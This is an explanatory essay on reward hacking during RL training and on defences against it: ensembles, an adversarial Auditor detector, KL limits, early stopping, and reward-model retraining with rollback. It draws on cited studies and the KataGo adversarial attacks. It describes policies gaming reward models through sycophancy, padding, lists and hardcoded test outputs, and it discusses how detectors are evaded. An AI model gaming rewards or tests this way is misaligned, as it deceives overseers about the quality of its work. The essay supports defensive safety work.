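A hardened reward model still makes errors that its tests missed, so developers usually add safeguards during RL. They can combine several reward models, train a detector for suspicious responses, limit how far the policy drifts, or stop early. They can also retrain the reward model partway through on exploits the policy has found. Most research on classifier defenses didn't consider this option.

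### Combining weak defenses

Combining several protections seems sensible because an exploit would have to get past all of them. He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested this idea on image classifiers in *Adversarial Example Defenses*. They ran adaptive attacks on three combined defenses and measured how much an image had to change, in Euclidean distance, before it fooled the whole system.

- Feature squeezing classifies an image three times: unaltered, with fewer colors, and after smoothing. It flags the image if the three answers differ too much.
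- A specialist ensemble adds classifiers that each know only some of the classes to one that knows them all, and distrusts an image on which they disagree.
- A detector ensemble flags an image if any of three independently designed detectors flags it.

| Defense and images | Change needed with no defense | Against the strongest single part | Against the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing, handwritten digits | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
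| Feature squeezing, CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Specialist ensemble, handwritten digits | 1.38 | – | 2.50 |
| Detector ensemble, CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | – | 0.18 |

All three combinations failed against small changes. On CIFAR-10, feature squeezing even looked weaker than color reduction alone, but the 0.95 for color reduction probably came from a poorly optimized attack, because any image that gets the same wrong answer in all three versions also fools the color-reduced version.

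He et al. attributed the detector ensemble's weakness to transfer, meaning that images built to evade one detector often evaded another. Images built to evade either of two detectors also evaded the third, 92% of the time for one and 96% for the other, so adding the third gave little extra protection. Images built against the third evaded the other two only about 20% of the time. A second defense is therefore useful to the extent that it catches attacks that get past the first.

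The same should hold in RL. A policy receives a single reward, however many models contribute to it, and training raises that reward. The policy is a weaker attacker than He's, but like He's attacker, it optimizes against the whole combination at once.

### Averaging reward models

An ensemble combines the scores that several reward models give the same response. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared using the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

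Suppose five reward models score an exploit at 4.0, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1, and all score a good answer at about 0.8. The exploit's mean score is 0.9, so averaging still ranks it above the good answer. Taking the lowest score gives the exploit −0.1, and subtracting half the variance from the mean gives it about −0.3, so both cautious rules rank the good answer higher. But if all five models score a padded answer at 2.0, all three rules also give it 2.0 and rank it above the good answer.

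Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. In some experiments, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human judges. With best-of-n sampling, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models improved the final gold reward by about 30% without reversed labels and about 75% with them. The two cautious rules for combining the ensemble's scores showed no overoptimization up to 12,500 samples per prompt, but averaging the scores did when labels were reversed.

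Overoptimization was harder to prevent in RL. Without a KL penalty, the ensemble's cautious rules reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it, with almost no loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which made the final policy noticeably worse. The ensemble therefore helped RL mainly by allowing a much weaker penalty.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each. All 25 had similar accuracy on ordinary comparisons. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time.

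This diversity made ensembles more useful. In one summarization test, responses chosen by a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time on average. An ensemble that shared one pretraining run reached 87.3%, and one with five different pretraining runs reached 90%. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may have shared some of the ensemble's errors. The RL policies showed more overoptimization when a separately trained language model judged them instead.

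Even the diverse ensembles had exploits in common:

- Policies trained to be helpful learned to write lists. About 8% of the responses in the preference data contained a list, but after RL against the ensemble the share was roughly 50%.
- Policies trained to summarize Reddit posts doubled the length of their summaries and copied more from the original text.
- Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong.

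Lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected responses, so a developer who looked for exploits by counting cues in the preference data would have missed this one. Eisenstein and colleagues suggested that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction once a policy moves far from the training data, so their agreement looks like confidence.

A short calculation shows how quickly shared errors limit an ensemble. Suppose each reward model's error has a standard deviation of 1, and any two models' errors have a correlation of ρ. The average of n models then has an error variance of

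ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

The second term shrinks as the developer adds models, but the first doesn't. With Gaussian errors and a KL budget of 8 nats, the largest mean error against one model is 4, as calculated earlier. For an ensemble it becomes:

| Correlation between errors | Five models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| 0.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved a more general version that doesn't assume Gaussian errors. As the number of reward models in the ensemble, n, grows, the optimal policy's gold reward approaches what it would be if the policy had optimized the average of all the reward models that training could produce. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A large ensemble therefore solves the problem if that average equals the gold reward, but if the average favors long answers, the policy will reliably write long answers.

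Coste's more optimistic results may be partly due to the choice of gold reward model, since they wouldn't show exploits that the gold model also scores highly. A developer who can't afford separate pretraining runs could build the ensemble from different open base models, though these would still share some biases from being trained on the same preferences.

### A detector trained against a hacking policy

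A developer can train a detector to recognize exploits instead of adding more reward models. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this in two stages.

In the first stage, a policy called the Hacker searches for exploits in a fixed reward model. A small network called the Auditor reads the reward model's last hidden state and estimates the probability A that a response is genuinely good. The Hacker's reward, apart from a KL penalty, is

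r(x, y) + 0.5 · log A

If a change to a response raises A from 0.21 to 0.89, the Hacker gains 0.72. The Hacker therefore learns to look for exploits the Auditor misses, while the Auditor keeps training on the Hacker's latest attempts and on a store of older ones that still fool it.

The Auditor also needs labels, since some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses may be good. Beigi and colleagues labeled a response as an exploit if it outscored the preferred response in the preference data and its hidden state differed from the rejected response's in a direction unlike the one from the rejected to the preferred response. This avoids human labeling but can miss an exploit that the reward model represents as an ordinary improvement.

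In the second stage, the Auditor no longer changes, and a new policy trains on the reward

r(x, y) · A^γ

where γ is 2 or 3. With γ = 2, a genuine response with a score of 0.90 and an A of 0.89 keeps a reward of 0.71. An exploit with the same score and an A of 0.21 keeps only 0.04. The formula requires positive scores. Multiplying a score of −2 by a small number would bring it closer to zero, and so reward the exploit.

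The table shows results for policies based on Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means passing visible tests by cheating, for instance by writing the expected outputs into the program.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Summary length, tokens | Code gaming | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
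| Ordinary RL | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| RL with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The Auditor reduced all three exploits the most and barely reduced helpfulness. The ensemble removed about half of the sycophancy that RL had added but only 31% of the code gaming, as one would expect if its members shared errors.

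The Hacker was trained to evade the Auditor only while the Auditor could still learn from the Hacker's attacks. Beigi and colleagues didn't report training a new Hacker against the finished Auditor, a kind of test that many detectors for adversarial images failed. They say the Auditor outperforms a retrained reward model because the retrained model is "a one-time fix that the policy can eventually route around". But the Auditor is also fixed during the second stage, so a policy could eventually find a way around it too.

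The second stage is a milder test of evasion, because a policy earns more when A is higher. Code gaming still ended at 18.4%, almost five times its rate before RL, so some cheating either went undetected by the Auditor or was still worthwhile despite the discount.

It is also unclear how well the Auditor detects exploits. In one evaluation of sycophancy, it gave a genuine response a higher A than an exploit 82% of the time. In another, it misclassified 6.8% of one type of response and 8.6% of the other. With those error rates, it would have given the genuine response a higher A at least 85% of the time in the first evaluation, so the two evaluations must have used different responses, and the second set was probably easier to classify.

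The Auditor works best on exploits like those it has seen. When Beigi and colleagues trained it on sycophancy and tested it on length, or the reverse, it ranked genuine responses above exploits 75% to 77% of the time. When they trained it on either of these and tested it on code gaming, or the reverse, the figure was 55% to 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. Before relying on an Auditor, a developer should hold it fixed and train several new Hackers against it, with different random seeds and at least as many scored responses as the planned RL run. People or hidden tests should then check whether the responses with both a high score and a high A are good.

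### What a KL limit and early stopping cost

A KL penalty doesn't depend on recognizing an exploit, so it also gives some protection against unknown ones. However, it discourages useful changes too. In Beigi's experiments, it reduced code gaming by 13 percentage points but lowered helpfulness by 9 points and the share of hidden tests passed by 2.3 percentage points.

The limits used in practice can also be too loose for a mathematical guarantee. In one set of RL experiments described below, policies drifted 50 to 200 nats or more from the reference policy. At 200 nats, the Gaussian ceiling on the mean error is 20 standard deviations, which rules out almost nothing. Such a loose limit can still help if RL is inefficient at finding exploits, but only an experiment can show whether it does.

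Developers who train in several rounds should keep measuring KL divergence from the original reference policy. If they instead measure it from the policy at the start of each round, four rounds with a limit of 20 nats each can take the policy far more than 20 nats from the original.

Early stopping doesn't discourage useful changes during the run, but it requires an independent measure of quality, because reward model scores usually keep rising even when quality falls. Suppose people compare the policy's responses with the reference policy's on 400 prompts at each checkpoint. If the policy wins about 60% of the comparisons, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points. The difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a fall from 62% to 58% could be chance, but a fall to 52% almost certainly isn't.

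The checks also have to be frequent, because exploits develop at different speeds. In Beigi's ordinary RL runs, quality on the length task peaked early and then declined. Sycophancy appeared only after long training. Code gaming appeared earliest and most suddenly, and performance fell below its level before RL.

### Retraining after the policy has moved

In most tests of classifier defenses, the defender publishes a fixed model and the attacker then looks for its errors. But in RL, if the policy finds an exploit, people can label examples of it and the developer can retrain the reward model before continuing. The reward model then only needs to be right about the responses that the policy is likely to produce before the next update.

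In comments on *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, the pessimistic 2023 post by Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, researchers disagreed about how much this helps. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that RL with regular human feedback doesn't require a robust reward model. He said that poor robustness only means people have to provide more feedback, and that larger models seemed to need less of it. Greenblatt thought exploits of the reward model would mostly make training less productive, and that companies would have a strong commercial reason to fix them.

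Gleave accepted much of this. If the corrections never caught up, the policy might move from one exploit to the next, which Gleave called "useless, but probably not that dangerous". But the extra feedback needed could be enormous. It might grow linearly with the number of flaws if the reward model generalizes well from each correction, but it could grow exponentially if people have to correct most exploits individually.

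Suppose a policy can combine 20 tricks, such as padding, flattery and invented citations. A reward model that learns each trick separately needs 20 sets of corrections, but one that learns to reject only the exact combinations it has seen could need more than a million, because 20 tricks have 2²⁰ − 1 possible combinations. At that point, as Gleave noted, people might as well score the policy's responses directly.

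Gleave also worried that the temporary rewards could have lasting effects. A policy rewarded for an exploit may have learned something harmful, and later corrections might teach it to hide the behavior rather than stop. Greenblatt doubted that occasional training on exploits would change how a policy generalizes.

Gleave's proposed remedy was to roll the policy back:

1. Train the policy against the current reward model.
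2. Collect human feedback on the resulting responses and retrain the reward model.
3. Return the policy to its last checkpoint and train it again with the new reward model.
4. Repeat until people approve of the result, then save a new checkpoint.

The final policy then never keeps what it learned from an exploit that people caught. Gleave expected this to need more feedback than ordinary RL, and suggested using the extra amount to measure how much poor robustness matters. Greenblatt asked what safety benefit better robustness would have beyond saving feedback. They didn't fully settle the question, though Gleave later came to prefer describing the problem in terms of how much feedback is needed.

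Both positions depend on people being able to recognize an exploit. If the judges prefer the exploit, more feedback reinforces it, and a rollback only gives the policy another chance to learn it. Gleave made this point about tasks that are too complex for people to judge. The policy that fooled two OpenAI models with invented rules shows how the same failure can occur when AI models provide the feedback.

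### What happened when researchers hardened KataGo

Researchers can use the game of Go to test whether repeated corrections eventually make a system robust. The rules determine who won, so the developers of the superhuman program KataGo don't need human judges to label a successful attack.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs solely to beat KataGo. The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early. This adversary won 99% of games when KataGo chose moves without looking ahead, but lost when KataGo searched just 32 positions per move. After the team blocked this trick, a new adversary learned to lure KataGo into building a ring of stones and then capture the ring. The new adversary won 76% of games even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move.

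Blocking the first trick did make KataGo harder to attack. According to Gleave's post, an adversary could decisively beat the original KataGo after 0.3% as much training as KataGo itself had received, but needed about 6% against the hardened version. That twentyfold increase is a large improvement, though 6% is still little for a well-funded attacker.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested stronger defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They studied a version of KataGo trained on hand-built examples of the ring attack, a version hardened through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a Go program with a different kind of neural network. Some of these defenses stopped known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three defenses. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring attack.

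This supports Gleave's concern about generalization. The hardened programs had learned to resist particular versions of the attack without learning to judge ring-shaped groups correctly in general. A reward model might similarly learn to reject invented journal articles but still reward invented court cases.

But Go differs from RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) in ways that matter for Greenblatt's argument. The Go adversary has no KL limit, and it gains only by beating KataGo, whereas an RLHF policy can also gain by giving better answers. The adversary also attacks a fixed opponent after the last round of hardening, while an RLHF developer can inspect the last RL run and discard the policy if it has found an exploit. The Go results are therefore good evidence that a few rounds of retraining won't make a reward model robust to a dedicated attacker. They are much weaker evidence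 on whether retraining can keep an ordinary policy improving.

In another respect, Go is easier for the defender than RLHF, because the final score reveals every successful attack, whereas an RLHF exploit that nobody notices never becomes training data.

### Retraining reward models between rounds of RL

The most direct evidence comes from *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), which describes four rounds of RL with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled them, and a new 70-million-parameter reward model learned from the labels. The policy then trained for 6,000 steps with a very small KL penalty.

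Retraining the reward model helped considerably. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the reference policy kept a positive gold reward even at high KL divergence. The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold reward narrowed with each round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some overoptimization remained.

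Wolf and colleagues compared several ways to reuse earlier work:

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Pool all rounds, sample from all rounds, or use only the latest | Pooling was best, especially between 50 and 200 nats |
| Reward model | Use the latest, average the scores of all, or average their weights | Little difference with 70 million parameters |
| Starting policy | Reference policy, latest policy, or a blend | The reference policy was the most reliable |

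Pooling provided more data as well as more variety, with four times as much data by the fourth round. But reward models trained on only the latest 1,000 prompts also did much better than those from the first round, so labels on the current policy's responses seem to be useful in themselves. With larger reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores from every round's reward model, or taking the lowest score, worked nearly as well as pooling the data.

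The results on which policy to start each round from support rollback. Policies that continued from the previous round had to recover from that round's overoptimization, and often couldn't. When Wolf and colleagues always continued from the latest policy, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. They attributed this partly to a loss of variety in the policy's responses, which leaves RL with fewer alternatives to reinforce. Blending the latest policy with its starting point worked better on average, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

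This is a more ordinary problem than the hidden behavior that Gleave feared, but it has the same remedy. It also partly answers Greenblatt's question about what rollback adds, because correcting the reward model alone didn't repair the policy. Rollback requires more RL. Four rounds of 6,000 steps total 24,000, and only the last 6,000 contribute directly to the final policy.

Continuing from an overoptimized policy can also make the new preference data less informative. If the policy pads every answer, both responses in each pair are padded, and the label can't show whether padding is bad. Pairing some of its responses with unpadded ones from the reference policy would avoid this. Wolf and colleagues took both responses from the latest policy, so retraining may work better than they found.

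In a newer experiment, Beigi (2026) retrained the reward model on the Hacker's responses. This removed 73% of the sycophancy that ordinary RL had added and 79% of the added length, but only 46% of the added code gaming. The corrections carried over to a newly trained policy, which counts against the most pessimistic version of Gleave's argument. But they carried over unevenly, and the experiment included only one round of correction.

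Neither experiment measures how the need for feedback grows. To find out, a developer could record how many human judgments it takes in each round to bring the exploit rate below, say, 2%, then repeat the process with longer RL runs and more capable policies. If doubling the length of RL roughly doubles the number of judgments, Greenblatt's view looks right. If the number rises much faster, or the same kind of exploit keeps returning in new forms, the situation is closer to Go.

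For now, the evidence favors Greenblatt on tasks where judges can recognize exploits. Wolf's policies improved with only 1,000 labeled pairs per round. But the judge in that experiment was the gold model, which by definition never mistakes an exploit for a good response, and the policies were small. The results don't apply to tasks where people are easily fooled.

### A schedule for retraining, rollback and stopping

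Before RL begins, the developer should save the reference policy, set a limit on KL divergence from it, and reserve enough human judgments for several rounds. If the budget allows, the developer should use a few reward models built on different base models, combine their scores with one of the cautious rules, and add a small KL penalty.

In a run of 500,000 scored responses, checking after every 50,000 gives ten checks. At each one, people compare the policy with the reference policy on 400 prompts and read the 30 highest-scoring responses. This takes about 4,000 comparisons in total. A checkpoint is approved if the readers find no exploit and the win rate hasn't clearly fallen. The thresholds below are reasonable starting points, but no experiment has tested them together.

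| Sign | Action |
|---|---|
| The score and the human win rate both rise, and readers find no exploit | Approve the checkpoint and continue |
| The score suddenly rises faster, or the reward models disagree more | Check now instead of waiting |
| Readers find the same exploit in two or more of the top 30 responses | Retrain the reward model and roll back to the last approved checkpoint |
| The win rate falls by more than 7 points | Roll back, look for the cause, and retrain once people have identified it |
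| The exploit returns soon after a rollback | Roll back to the reference policy |
| A corrected exploit returns twice in new forms | Pause RL and harden the reward model against the whole family |
| Two rounds of retraining bring no clear gain in the win rate | Stop and keep the best approved checkpoint |
| The policy reaches the KL limit | Stop, even if the score is still rising |
| Judges can't agree on whether the top responses are good | Stop until better judges or methods are available |

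Like the original hardening, retraining starts from scratch and uses all the earlier preference data plus the new exploits and good responses that resemble them. Before RL resumes, the new model should rank the known exploits below better responses to the same prompts and pass the held-out attack test again.

Suppose readers find an exploit after 250,000 responses, having approved the checkpoint at 200,000. Rolling back to that checkpoint loses a tenth of the planned run, while restarting from the reference policy loses half. Wolf and colleagues tested only the full reset and two ways of continuing, so rolling back relies on the assumption that the approved checkpoint hasn't begun to learn the exploit. The developer can check this by searching the checkpoint's responses for early signs, such as a few more lists than the reference policy writes.

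Gleave's post suggests another use for rollback. The developer can train two policies from the same checkpoint, one with the old reward model and one with the new, and compare their responses. If the responses to some prompts are very different, people should read those first, because at least one of the reward models is probably wrong about them.
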